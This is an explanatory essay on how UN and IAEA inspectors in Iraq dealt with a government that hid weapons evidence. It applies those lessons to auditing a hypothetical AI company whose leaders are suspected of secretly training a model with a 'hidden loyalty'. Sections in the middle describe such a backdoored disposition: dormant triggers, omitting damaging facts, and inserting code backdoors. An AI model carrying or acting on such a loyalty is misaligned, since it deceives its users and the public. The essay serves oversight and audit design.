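# What UN weapons inspections in Iraq teach about auditing an organization that conceals

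## The powers UN inspectors had in Iraq, and the AI company whose leaders are suspected

Between 1991 and 2003, inspectors from the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to establish whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the Gulf War early the next year, the victors made disarmament a condition of the cease-fire. The Iraqi government hid equipment, burned papers and coached witnesses, and in the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of what it was hiding. The inspectors uncovered most of the weapons programmes, but they could never show that nothing was left. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, largely on the claim that Iraq still had such weapons, but the search that followed found no stockpiles.

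Investigators could face a similar difficulty at an AI company whose leaders were suspected of secretly training a model to serve them. The company would control the servers, records and staff that could confirm or dispel the suspicion, much as the Iraqi state controlled its factories, archives and scientists.

### Resolution 687 and the letters of May 1991

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to accept the destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" of all its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants and laboratories used to develop and make them. Iraq also had to give up anything usable for a nuclear weapon and promise never to rebuild any of this. Within fifteen days it had to submit a declaration, a formal account of what it had, how much, and where. Inspectors would then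 visit the declared sites and any others they named.

The Council split the work by type of weapon. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA was responsible for nuclear weapons. The IAEA already inspected civilian nuclear plants, including Iraq's, but those routine inspections had missed an entire weapons programme, according to an article in The Conversation. For the new task, the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, set up a special unit outside the normal inspection system, the IAEA Action Team. According to Thome, a former member, it started with a chief, three senior professionals and two clerical staff. The Council gave UNSCOM the power to name undeclared sites for both bodies, so the nuclear inspectors depended on UNSCOM whenever they wanted to inspect a new site.

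Resolution 687 provided for inspections but did not specify the inspectors' rights. UN officials drafted a list of rights and sent it to Baghdad on 6 May as a proposed exchange of letters. Tucker (1996) reports in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that Iraq at first rejected the list as an infringement of its sovereignty, and accepted it only under heavy pressure from the Council, including an implicit threat of renewed war. The Iraqi foreign minister's letter of acceptance is dated 17 May, but the UN counts the rights from 14 May, when the first inspectors arrived, because the letters were to take effect on their arrival.

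The United Nations (1991) published the text. Under it, inspectors could:

- move anywhere in Iraq without advance notice, and enter any site, above or below ground, several at once if they wished;
- request, examine and copy any record, and keep or remove any relevant item;
- conduct interviews;
- take samples of any kind and send them abroad for analysis;
- photograph from the ground and from the air, and install monitoring equipment;
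- use their own vehicles, aircraft, radios and satellite links.

Iraq had no right to refuse. Tucker, who had served as an UNSCOM inspector, called the result "the most intrusive international inspection regime ever implemented". He explained that the winners of a war had imposed it on the loser, and that no state would agree to as much in an ordinary treaty negotiation.

The list still had gaps. It granted interviews but did not say who else could be in the room, and Iraqi officials, whom the inspectors called minders, came to sit in on them and to follow every site visit with a video camera. In *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq*, Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, calls its acceptance of minders a mistake. He remembered junior workers shaking with fear at the thought of giving an answer that the government had not approved. Neither the letters nor the resolution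 ordered Iraq to preserve its paperwork. The letters entitled Iraq to know which site a team was inspecting and who led the team, but they set no minimum warning. This allowed no-notice inspections, in which the inspectors do not announce the target before they arrive, and challenge inspections, in which they visit an undeclared place because of a specific suspicion.

### Iraq declares, inspectors verify

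On paper, the inspectors' job was narrow. Iraq would declare its weapons, the inspectors would check the declaration, and the Council would act on their report. The burden of proof lay on Iraq. Duelfer stresses that the inspectors were meant to judge whether Iraq had fully declared and accounted for its weapons, not to work out what illicit capability it had left. An inspector who has to find a hidden weapon fails if the weapon is hidden well enough, but one who has to be convinced can report after a year of evasions that he is not, and the party doing the hiding then faces the consequences.

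Much of UNSCOM's checking was a form of bookkeeping called a material balance. Inspectors collected figures on what Iraq had imported and produced, subtracted what it had used, destroyed or handed over, and demanded an explanation of the remainder. If Iraq had bought a hundred missiles, fired sixty and shown inspectors the wreckage of thirty, it would have had to account for the other ten. The method depends on an accurate starting figure, so a government that wants to hide ten missiles can declare that it bought only ninety.

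Iraq's false declarations were still useful. UNSCOM circulated the early ones to about sixty governments, and some replied with intelligence on places that Iraq had left out. Inspectors could also learn from the text alone. In an example from Tucker, Iraq at first named ten scientists in its biological programme, and UNSCOM noticed that the list had leaders and technicians but hardly anyone in between. It concluded that Iraq was hiding people, and eventually counted more than 150. But the Iraqis worked out what the inspectors had found out and adjusted each new declaration to match, so the inspectors often already knew what Iraq was newly admitting.

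Economic and military pressure backed this procedure. The embargo on Iraq's exports, mainly oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything the disarmament clauses required, and any of the five permanent members could block that agreement. The Council had also acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to authorise force, and Iraq's acceptance of the terms brought the cease-fire into effect. By Duelfer's count, Western governments bombed Iraq in support of inspections only twice, in January 1993 and December 1998. The threat of force had more effect than the bombing. The Conversation's article credits Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, with choosing his moments, so that Iraq often backed down before anyone had to carry out a threat.

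Both pressures had a weakness that Iraq found early. The Council would not go to war over a minor obstruction such as a locked door. If an Iraqi official claimed to have lost the key to a room, the chief inspector had to decide whether to complain to New York, and it was usually not worth doing. Duelfer describes Iraq learning to keep its obstruction just below the level at which the Council would respond. The embargo hurt ordinary Iraqis far more than it hurt their rulers, and governments on the Council grew uneasy about prolonging it over a few unexplained items.

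Accounts differ on who carried the burden of proof by the late 1990s. Duelfer thinks it had slid from Iraq to the inspectors, since Council members had begun asking UNSCOM to justify each remaining doubt. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, describes the inspectors putting the onus on Iraq more and more heavily after 1995, until Iraq had to prove a negative, in many cases "a mission impossible". Both accounts can be right, because the formal burden stayed on Iraq, where Resolution 687 had put it, while the political patience needed to enforce it ran out. Iraq had made its own position worse through its unilateral destruction of 1991, the secret disposal of banned items with no inspector present, which removed much of the evidence that could later have cleared it.

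Duelfer was writing while Washington debated an invasion. He assumed that the regime still valued such weapons more than its oil income, and so predicted that renewed inspections would fail. The search after 2003, part of which he led, found that the earlier inspections had left Iraq disarmed, which undercuts his forecast. His first-hand account of how obstruction worked day by day is more reliable. UNMOVIC was judging its own work when it concluded that the system succeeded "to a large degree", but the post-war search supports that conclusion. Iraq's obstruction was a poor guide to what it possessed, because it kept obstructing after it had disarmed, partly to keep its enemies unsure of what weapons it had.

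### Timeline, 1991 to 2003

Most of these dates come from the UN's chronology of UNSCOM and UNMOVIC's chronology of its own work. The dates for late 1998 come from The Christian Science Monitor's *Timeline*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3–6 April 1991 | The Security Council adopts Resolution 687; Iraq accepts it |
| 18 April 1991 | Iraq declares some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and denies having a biological weapons programme |
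| 14 May 1991 | The inspectors' rights take effect |
| June 1991 | Iraqis fire warning shots as inspectors try to stop vehicles carrying nuclear equipment |
| September 1991 | Iraq holds an IAEA team in a car park for four days over documents |
| March 1992 | Iraq admits to 89 more missiles and to further chemical weapons, and says it destroyed most of these items itself in 1991 |
| January 1993 | Iraq bars UNSCOM's aircraft; France, Britain and the United States bomb sites in southern Iraq |
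| November 1993 | Iraq accepts long-term monitoring |
| July 1995 | Iraq admits that it had an offensive biological weapons programme |
| August 1995 | Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, leaves for Jordan; Iraq hands over a large store of documents |
| June 1996 | Iraq blocks visits to sites that UNSCOM links to the "concealment mechanism", its name for the people and procedures that hid banned items |
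| November 1997 | Iraq orders UNSCOM's American staff out of the country |
| February 1998 | The UN Secretary-General negotiates special rules for eight "presidential sites" |
| October–December 1998 | Iraq ends cooperation; inspectors leave on 16 December; the United States and Britain bomb Iraq for four days |
| 17 December 1999 | The Council creates UNMOVIC to replace UNSCOM |
| November 2002 | Resolution 1441 gives Iraq a "final opportunity"; inspections resume on 27 November |
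| 7 December 2002 | Iraq submits a new declaration |
| 18 March 2003 | The inspectors withdraw; the invasion follows within days |

### What a hidden loyalty would be

These systems are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. In the first stage of building one, called pre-training, a program adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous library of writing. The model can then continue almost any text in almost any voice. The next stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves. Staff assemble example conversations for it to imitate. They also have it produce answers that people, other models or automatic tests score, and the training program shifts the weights towards the answers that scored well. Post-training largely settles what the model will refuse, how frank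 it is, and whose wishes it puts first when the company, the customer and the public want different things.

A hidden loyalty is a disposition, secretly trained into an AI model, to serve particular people against its users or the public. If a company's chief executive arranged for one, the model might answer nearly every question as well as its competitors, but omit damaging facts when a journalist or regulator asked it to summarise the executive's dealings. If it wrote software for a government ministry, it might include a backdoor known only to the executive's circle. The disposition could stay dormant until a certain name or kind of task came up, in which case ordinary testing would probably never trigger it.

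A hidden loyalty is, by definition, both secret and intentional. A company that announces that its own rules override its customers' instructions has a policy, which people can read and object to. If a model flatters its maker because flattering articles happened to be common in the training text, that is an unintended bias. These are hard to tell apart from a hidden loyalty by examining only the finished model, because its weights don't store the rules it learned in training as readable sentences. Testers may catch the model favouring someone, but to learn who arranged it they would need the training examples, the scoring instructions, the logs of who changed what, or a person who was there.

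Nobody has shown that any AI company has done this. The company discussed below is hypothetical, and its leaders are assumed to be under suspicion, as Iraq's leaders were when inspectors arrived in 1991.

### When the suspects run the controls

Large companies guard against tampering by restricting who can change training data, logging the changes, requiring a second engineer to approve code, and employing security staff and internal auditors. These measures are meant to catch employees who act against the company's wishes, and they may work well for that. But here the suspects are the company's leaders. They decide who has access and how long the company keeps its logs, appoint the head of security and can dismiss her, set the scope of the internal audit, and write much of what the board of directors reads.

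An internal review that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of innocence. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a review would find nothing at 95 of 100 honest companies, and at 90 of 100 companies whose leaders had planted a hidden loyalty and could steer the review. Someone who gave the accusation a 10% chance of being true before the clean report should still give it about 9.5% afterward. If an outside inquiry would find nothing at the same 95 honest companies but at only 30 of the guilty ones, its clean report would lower the figure to about 3.4%. The value of a clean report depends on how often a guilty company would get one, and leaders who control the inquiry will get one nearly every time.

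Even innocent leaders cannot clear themselves with a report from people they employ. If the company has deleted its old training logs to save on storage, it may be unable to clear itself at all, a position close to Iraq's after 1991.

Leaders cannot do all of this alone, however. Other people have to prepare the training examples and run the job on expensive machines, and any of them could refuse, keep a copy or talk. The number of people needed is uncertain, but a few trusted engineers with wide permissions might be enough, and a group that small is less likely to leak than a national weapons programme with thousands of workers.

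The inspectors in Iraq were also backed by a Council resolution, an oil embargo and the threat of bombing. No comparable authority oversees an AI company, and what outsiders see inside one depends mostly on what the company has agreed to show them. But a company is subject to a state's laws, courts and police. It buys equipment and services from other firms, which keep their own records, and its employees can leave without needing political asylum. Some of the inspectors' methods may therefore work better on a company than they did on Iraq, and others may not work at all, depending on whether the company offers the conditions each method relied on.

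## Surprise inspections: the uranium-enrichment magnets of June 1991

Within six weeks of gaining the right to arrive unannounced, the inspectors tested it. The IAEA's first team had gone to Iraq in mid-May 1991, and the Iraqis had mostly cooperated. Iraq's nuclear declaration dealt mainly with the Tuwaitha research centre outside Baghdad. Thome recalls that the Iraqi staff there helped with measurements and readily showed the team some pits in farmland where they had buried highly enriched uranium at the height of the bombing.

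The IAEA told the UN Security Council that many buildings at the site had disappeared. Bombs had flattened many of them, but Iraqi crews had also cleared large areas during and after the war, and nearly all the records were missing. According to Tucker, the Iraqis had razed one of the missing buildings, a test hall for uranium-enrichment magnets, and covered it with earth before the team arrived.

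### A puzzle in the satellite images

American analysts had satellite images of large saucer-shaped objects in Iraq but could not identify them. In June a human source told the second IAEA team that they were magnets from calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by raising the share of uranium-235, the lighter form that a bomb needs. A calutron sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply than those of the heavier ones. The two forms land in different places, so operators can collect them separately. The United States had used the method in the 1940s and then largely forgotten it.

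Tucker reports that Iraq chose calutrons partly because it expected Western analysts to look for plants that resembled their own. Iraq also knew roughly what American satellites could see, because the United States had shared images with it during its war with Iran in the 1980s. The main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, had no visible power supply because its electricity came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away. It had no security fence because it stood inside a large military zone. Iraq had bought the magnets, 4.5 metres across, as rough castings from a European foundry and finished them at home. It told inspectors that Tarmiya was for testing high-voltage transformers. When the inspectors saw their first calutrons, Iraq called them mass spectrometers, which are laboratory instruments that work on the same principle.

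In the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991), the American delegate lists "a former Iraqi nuclear official" among his government's sources. *Disarming Iraq* (Phillips, 2002) quotes David Kay, who led the second IAEA team, on the first Iraqi to defect after the war. The man faked his own death on the road to Mosul, then described the calutron process. Within two months a journalist had published the story and, by Kay's account, the man's relatives were dead, "down to second cousins". Tucker, Kay and the delegate were probably referring to the same person, though none names him.

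### From Abu Ghraib to Fallujah

The second team worked in Iraq from 22 June to 4 July. The IAEA lists six sites that the team inspected, or tried to inspect, at short notice, including Tarmiya, Fallujah and an army barracks at Abu Ghraib. American officials had told the inspectors that Iraq was stripping its nuclear sites and using the barracks as a temporary store.

According to a photograph caption in the United Nations' *Field Coverage*, the Iraqis turned the team away from the barracks on 23 and 25 June and let it in on 26 June. The American delegate told the UN Security Council that evening that Iraqi work crews had been "frantically removing the equipment" while officials kept the inspectors out, and that at one point the team had to move aside so that heavy vehicles could drive in. The inspection fell on a religious holiday, and the British delegate observed that the holiday had not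 slowed the crews. The chief inspector had ordered the Iraqis to leave everything in place, but they ignored him, and the equipment was gone by the time the inspectors entered.

With help from American satellite intelligence, UNSCOM's headquarters in New York followed the trucks to a military transport depot in Fallujah and passed the location to the team over a secure link. The inspectors reached the depot on 28 June as the flatbed trucks were driving out with the magnets. They chased the trucks and took photographs, and Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads to make them back off.

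Accounts of the episode differ on dates and locations. Tucker dates all of it to 28 June, though the refusals at Abu Ghraib came earlier. An UNSCOM briefing in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008) also dates the photographs to 28 June but places them at Abu Ghraib. They were more likely taken at Fallujah, because by then the inspectors had already entered the Abu Ghraib barracks and found the equipment missing.

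The photographs changed Iraq's policy within days. According to the briefing, Iraq later admitted that it had set up a high-level committee on 30 June, under Tariq Aziz, then deputy prime minister, to decide what to do about the weapons and materials it had kept. On 7 July Iraq declared its nuclear programme to the IAEA and UNSCOM, but it went on hiding a crash effort to build a bomb and its work on gas centrifuges, another way of enriching uranium. UNSCOM understood that the same committee had ordered the unilateral destruction of banned items that summer.

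### Why surprise worked

Iraq could keep the magnets hidden as long as it moved them at its own pace. When inspectors arrived at the right barracks, Iraq had to either leave the magnets for the team to find once it got in, or load objects several metres wide onto open trucks and drive them down roads that American satellites were watching. Either way, the inspectors could learn that Iraq's declaration was false.

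Iraq could escape only by clearing the site before anyone could look. The condition for a successful surprise is therefore an inequality:

*notice + delay at the gate < time needed to remove the evidence*

The notice period starts when the inspected party learns where the team is going, whether from an official letter, a tapped telephone or the direction of the convoy. The delay lasts until the team is inside, or can at least see every exit. The time on the right-hand side includes loading, driving away and cleaning up any traces.

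Suppose, in an invented example, that a crew needs six hours to empty a workshop. Inspectors who give half an hour's warning and wait an hour at the gate will still find the machines. But if someone overhears them naming their destination twelve hours before they arrive, they will find an empty room even if the guards let them straight in.

At Abu Ghraib, Iraq kept the gate closed for about three days, longer than it needed to clear the barracks. The French delegate, who counted four lost days, pointed out that traces of forbidden work could have gone too. The inspectors were also too late at Fallujah, where the trucks were already leaving. A day later they would have seen nothing, but they were late by only minutes and photographed the removal itself, which was nearly as damaging to Iraq as a discovery inside the depot.

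How long it takes to remove evidence depends on what it is. Calutron magnets take trucks, lifting gear and days of work, and a laboratory can take longer. Tucker reports that two weeks before UNSCOM's first biological team reached the laboratory at Salman Pak in August 1991, the Iraqis demolished the buildings that had housed fermenters and a chamber for testing airborne germs. They crushed the steel chamber, dumped it several kilometres away, bulldozed the site and spread fresh earth over it. But one person can carry off or burn a paper file in minutes. UNMOVIC doubted that inspections alone, "no matter how fast and targeted", could stop an inspected party from hiding or destroying its paperwork. An AI company's training logs would be closer to papers than to magnets in how quickly they could be removed.

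### No-notice visits and challenge visits

Tucker uses "no-notice" and "challenge" for the same kind of inspection, but an inspection can be one without being the other. In 1991 the two usually coincided, because a team that suspected an undeclared site would naturally try to arrive without warning. When the team returned to Abu Ghraib on 25 June, it was still challenging an undeclared site, but Iraq had known of its interest for two days. Under the rules of February 1998, Iraq received advance notice of inspections at the eight "presidential sites", and diplomats went in with the inspectors. Richard Spertzel, a former UNSCOM inspector whom Phillips quotes, said that with 24 hours' warning any country could hide even conclusive evidence of a biological weapons programme. Inspectors could also visit without notice a declared factory that nobody particularly suspected, to check that its production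 matched its declaration.

A no-notice visit to a declared factory depends only on keeping the date secret, while a challenge visit also depends on a good tip and provokes more resistance. Tucker found that minders and plant managers were cordial at declared sites but could quickly turn hostile when a team appeared at a site Iraq had wanted to hide.

In a typical challenge inspection, the UNSCOM team first studied a detailed map of the site that analysts had drawn from overhead photographs. It travelled by road or helicopter along a roundabout route, so that the minders accompanying it would not guess the target until the last moment. On arrival, the inspectors told the workers not to leave, and helicopters hovered over the perimeter to catch anyone carrying things out. The team then searched the buildings, questioned the staff and took samples.

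### What a surprise needed

Inspectors who can go anywhere still need to know where to look. Iraq had many thousands of buildings, bunkers and warehouses, and inspectors never entered most of them. In June 1991 they had an insider's account and satellite images of the barracks, but they had evidence that good for few later targets. Moving quickly did not help when the lead was wrong. In July 1991 the United States reported undeclared Scud missiles at an Iraqi base, and UNSCOM had a team in the country within 48 hours, but the missiles turned out to be decoys.

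The inspectors could chase the trucks to Fallujah only because someone could watch from above after the trucks left Abu Ghraib. At first UNSCOM relied on other people's satellite pictures, which were not always recent. They were so secret that UNSCOM could show them only to its chairman's office and to chief inspectors, and its staff could not keep copies. From September 1991 UNSCOM had the use of an American U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane. Its staff told the Americans what to photograph and kept the film for their own analysis.

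An inspection team also has to receive information about a moving target without the other side learning it. In later years UNSCOM and UNMOVIC encrypted some of the communications between New York and Baghdad and sent the most sensitive material by messenger. UNMOVIC accepted that the most advanced intelligence services might be able to break the codes, since the encryption only had to keep Iraq from reading the messages.

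The team also had to freeze the site so that nobody could take anything out during the delay. On paper, inspectors could enter any site and photograph it from the air, but the chief inspector's order at Abu Ghraib had no effect because he had no one to enforce it. In September 1997, according to Phillips's chronology, an Iraqi officer aboard an UNSCOM helicopter physically stopped an inspector from photographing vehicles that were moving suspiciously inside a site awaiting inspection. The Security Council could punish such conduct afterward, and its stern warning after the shots of June 1991 strengthened the inspectors' position, but threats could not bring back anything already removed.

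### Why later visits found so little

The early surprise visits to undeclared sites revealed much about the nuclear and missile programmes. After 1992, Tucker writes, inspectors repeatedly found nothing at sites where friendly intelligence services had expected Scuds, chemical or biological weapons, or nuclear material. Phillips cites a panel of former inspectors who concluded that only about half a dozen of UNSCOM's 260 inspections had really surprised the Iraqis. Phillips was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, and arguing that inspections would fail without a credible threat of war, so he had reason to choose a stark figure. But Tucker was not making that argument, and he had already described the same decline in 1996.

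The notice period explains much of this, and Iraq learned to lengthen it by spying. Its agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms, offices and conference rooms, tapped their telephones and listened to their radios. According to Phillips, they also worked against UNSCOM in Bahrain, where the teams assembled and trained, and at UN headquarters in New York. Iraq placed informers in UNSCOM's Baghdad office. In August 1995 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, flew to Jordan to meet Hussein Kamel, the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, who had just fled. According to *Der Spiegel*, whose account Tucker repeats, Kamel recognised Ekéus's interpreter as one of his own spies and refused to talk in front of him.

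Inspections of distant sites gave Iraq advance warning, because they required helicopters and Iraq demanded 15 hours' notice of any flight so that it could stand down its air defences. The teams tried to hide their destination by reserving a large block of airspace, but if the block contained only one place Iraq was worried about, Iraq knew where to send the trucks. Minders also held teams up by citing traffic or bad weather, and delays at the gate continued. In March 1996 Iraq kept inspectors who had come to search for missile launchers outside an underground Republican Guard barracks for 11 hours.

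Iraq also shortened the time it needed to clear a site. In the early years it had moved some nuclear equipment around the country on trucks. Later, former inspectors told Phillips's panel, it moved its most sensitive documents and materials to new hiding places every 30 days, so that a defector's information would be out of date before anyone could use it. UNMOVIC confirms that such information aged quickly. Weeks or months could pass while a foreign government questioned a defector, analysed what he said and passed it on.

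Tucker describes teams that arrived unannounced and found a site so carefully cleaned that someone must have expected them. The UN was slow to accept that it had a leak. Many of the inspectors came from armies or intelligence services and knew how to keep a secret, but the UN relied on exchanging information openly. Eventually UNSCOM set up secure rooms in Baghdad and New York, used call signs instead of names on the radio and restricted its reports, and UN staff checked the offices for bugs from time to time. Because this secrecy kept some teams from sharing their plans, they sometimes arrived at the same site at the same time, or made a "first" visit to a place that colleagues inspected regularly. UNMOVIC mentions that the remote cameras UNSCOM had installed at monitored factories provided a modest check on leaks, because they sometimes showed the Iraqis preparing for an inspection.

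Spying cannot account for every empty building. Iraq had unilaterally destroyed much of what it was hiding in 1991, so some of the tips after 1992 probably concerned things that no longer existed. Tucker, writing five years into the inspections, read the clean sites mainly as proof that Iraq had been forewarned, and in some cases it probably had been. But a team that finds an empty room cannot easily tell whether the occupants had a day's warning or had nothing to hide. Traces of a hurried clean-up would help it decide, but Iraq was experienced at removing them.

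### Two former inspectors' verdicts, and the claim of deterrence

Tucker concluded that intrusive access was necessary but not sufficient. He thought inspections would rarely find conclusive proof, especially in factories that also had a legitimate purpose. He valued short notice chiefly because a violator who has to rush the clean-up is more likely to make mistakes, and he thought UNSCOM got its best results by combining it with overhead images, trade records and repeated interviews.

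Robert Kelley, who took part in nuclear inspections in Iraq, South Africa and Libya, warns in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that inspectors who give away rights in their mandate find them hard to recover, and that their security has to meet the standard of classified work. He points to the IAEA's ordinary agreements with governments, which in theory allow it to demand a "special inspection". The IAEA has used that power only in two minor cases in about fifty years, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and Kelley considers the right forfeited. The 15-hour notice rule for helicopters fits his warning. The letters of May 1991 had set no minimum notice, but the inspectors accepted one for flight safety, a reason that was hard to refuse.

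Tucker and UNMOVIC also claim that inspections deter cheating even when they find nothing. Tucker argues that the risk of a sudden visit makes cheating more expensive and more dangerous, because the violator has to disguise, disperse and keep moving whatever he hides. UNMOVIC offers some evidence. Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis told interviewers that the inspections had discouraged them from restarting banned work. Iraq ran forbidden missile projects in 1992 and 1993, stopped them, according to UNMOVIC, once long-term monitoring was fully working, and resumed such work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country.

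The UNSCOM briefing published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies contradicts part of that account. It lists secret work on missile guidance in 1993 and 1994 that used people and facilities UNSCOM was already monitoring, and covert research into long-range missiles that lasted until 1995. Deterrence seems to have worked better against production, which needs large plants and imported materials, than against design work, which a few engineers could do in a building inspectors already knew. It is also hard to credit the deterrence to surprise in particular, because the cameras, import controls and embargo were in force over the same years, and the Iraqis who said they had been deterred were describing the whole system.

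## Seizing documents: the car-park stand-off of September 1991

The photographs of June 1991 proved that Iraq had been enriching uranium, and Iraq soon admitted it. But some reactors also run on enriched uranium, and Iraq still maintained that it had complied with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. The inspectors had found the machines and now needed evidence of what Iraq meant to do with them, which was most likely to be in the files of the people who had run the programme. On 22 September 1991 the IAEA's sixth inspection team, 44 people led by David Kay, began looking for those files.

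### Two raids in two days

American intelligence had pointed the team to two office buildings in the centre of Baghdad. Thorne (1992), who had led the previous IAEA inspection, explains in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the bomb project had secretly used both buildings and that a lapse in Iraqi security had left many papers inside.

The team entered before dawn. Kelley, who later became the Action Team's deputy leader, writes that many of its members were Arabic linguists, and that they had to decide quickly which of thousands of pages to take. The IAEA's own inspectors were used to measuring nuclear material at declared plants and had no practice in choosing an office from intelligence reports and searching its cabinets, so Americans led both raids.

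In the first raid, on Monday 23 September, inspectors found documents that seemed to show Iraq was developing nuclear weapons. Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that Iraqi soldiers took the papers and detained the team for more than 12 hours. Iraq later returned the papers, but according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership*, the inspectors found several items missing.

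The next day the team went to a small records office in a compound near its hotel, and this time the inspectors refused to give up the documents they took. Iraqi guards would not let them leave the car park with the papers, and the inspectors slept in their vehicles on top of them. The papers included personnel files, which Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman, wanted because they would show who the key scientists were and how the organisation was structured.

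Iraq's ambassador told the Security Council that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff (Government of Iraq, *Letter dated 24 September 1991*, 1991). The objection was legally weak because the letters of May 1991 let inspectors copy any record. But personnel files contain private information about people who may have done nothing wrong, so any investigator who copies them should expect the same complaint.

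The siege ended shortly before 1 a.m. on 28 September, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors*. Iraq let the papers go in return for a promise to catalogue them. Kay announced the end of the siege to CNN on a mobile phone. His team stayed in the car park until dawn because it did not want to move the documents in the dark. The inspectors left with 25,000 pages, 19 hours of videotape and more than 700 rolls of film.

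Iraq had taken the papers by force on Monday. To do the same on Tuesday, soldiers would have had to drag UN staff out of their cars in front of television crews, because the inspectors now had the documents under their own bodies. The Security Council was also in dispute with Iraq. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that on 23 September the Council's president issued a statement on Iraq's failure to accept an earlier resolution unconditionally. American military action was a real possibility that week.

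### What the progress reports proved

The most valuable papers were two progress reports on the weapons programme, written in Arabic. One of the searchers recognised what they were. According to Kelley, the inspectors quickly smuggled them out of Iraq, and translators in Vienna worked through them carefully. Thorne mentions only one such report, but the IAEA's account of its eighth inspection, in November 1991, refers to "reports", so Kelley is probably right that there were two.

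The documents described work on an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of uranium or plutonium until it can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Iraqi scientists had been developing a polonium-beryllium initiator, a small device at the centre of the bomb that releases neutrons at the right instant to start the reaction. They had also calculated how the metal would flow under the pressure of a simple implosion, and had started on the systems that would fire the explosives. None of this work had a plausible civilian purpose. Organisation charts and payrolls among the other seized documents showed that the programme was large and well funded.

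The UN's report on the seized documents also identified a site where Iraq had planned to design and produce a bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. Inspectors Find Secret Iraqi Center*. Allied intelligence had missed the site's importance, and aircraft had bombed it only lightly. It was almost certainly Al Atheer, which an IAEA team had visited that summer. Iraq had presented it as a materials science centre, and the inspectors could not prove otherwise. On 21 October, a month after the raids, Iraq admitted that it had built Al Atheer to serve the weapons programme as well.

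A week earlier Iraq had acknowledged doing research on weapon design. According to the IAEA's report on its seventh inspection, Iraq's written admission was valuable chiefly because it confirmed that the seized documents were genuine. The report also states that the team believed Iraq had made calculations and run experiments towards a basic weapon, but did not yet have a design it could produce.

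Kelley calls the two reports "key to the rest of the inspections for years". An inspector can learn from a magnet that someone was enriching uranium. A progress report also records which experiments the staff had run, what they had finished and what they planned to do next, and the inspectors could ask about each entry. In November 1991 they were asking about tests of the initiator, the X-ray machines that photograph metal during an implosion, and the energy the bomb would have released. Iraq gave vague answers, especially to questions drawn from the secret reports.

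The people who wrote the seized documents were reporting to their superiors and had no reason to mislead the UN. They may have had other reasons to distort the truth, since scientists working for Saddam Hussein's government would have wanted to look successful. But officials find it much harder to keep up a cover story when the questioner has read the internal account. The promised catalogue would have listed what the inspectors held, so if Iraq received a copy, it would have helped Iraq tailor its next declaration.

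Routine papers were useful too. Kelley writes that some of the best information on the programme came from its safety department, whose staff had to know about every site. Its reports on providing firefighting equipment helped inspectors map the whole enterprise. Tens of thousands of pages of telexes, brochures and purchase orders, mostly in English, led inspectors to Iraq's foreign suppliers.

### Two ministries that had time

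Nine months after the siege, UNSCOM received a tip that the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad held documents on Iraq's missiles. On 5 July 1992 it asked, without notice, to inspect the building, and Iraq refused. The stand-off lasted 17 days, until the Security Council threatened military action and Iraq backed down. Tucker reports that UNSCOM then got a full inspection, but he mentions no documents, and Iraq could easily have removed them during the stand-off.

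In March 1996 an UNSCOM team of 43 went looking for missile components and papers, and Iraq detained it five times in ten days. On 8 March the Iraqis barred the team from an Irrigation Ministry building. The inspectors camped outside and photographed everyone who went in or out. After 18 hours Ekéus and Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, agreed that part of the team could search the building, where they found a burning incinerator. Asked about it, Iraq's ambassador to the UN said, "Every building has some kind of smoke coming out." Charles Duelfer, then UNSCOM's deputy chairman, admitted that any incriminating documents had probably gone by then, if there had ever been any.

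Both searches came far too late by the measure that had decided the chase after the magnets. Watching the doors in 1996 did not help much either. Inspectors at the exits can catch a truck carrying magnets, but people can burn documents without leaving the building.

The Council backed the inspectors in both 1991 and 1992, and Iraq gave way each time. But in 1991 the inspectors already had the documents when Iraq refused to let them leave, so they kept the evidence throughout the stand-off. In 1992 and 1996 they were held outside, and every hour gave Iraq more time to destroy evidence. Political pressure can get inspectors into a building after two weeks, but it can't restore what was destroyed while they waited.

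### Choosing the right pages, and keeping them

The September raids also depended on people who could look at a page of Arabic and tell on the spot whether it was a progress report on a bomb or part of the payroll. Ten people reading all 25,000 pages at a minute per page would have needed about 42 hours, and before dawn on the first day the inspectors did not know how long Iraq would leave them alone.

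Inspectors could not use some of the seized material without help. They took 8-inch floppy disks from a Wang word processor that they could not easily read, and eventually gave the files to the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi agency that dealt with the inspectors, to copy and translate. According to Kelley, the files contained routine administrative material, although the party under investigation had made the copies. Building numbers caused a longer struggle. The inspectors had been using numbers from American maps, which they had shown to the Iraqis. When papers with Iraq's own numbering turned up, Iraq refused to say which building each number referred to.

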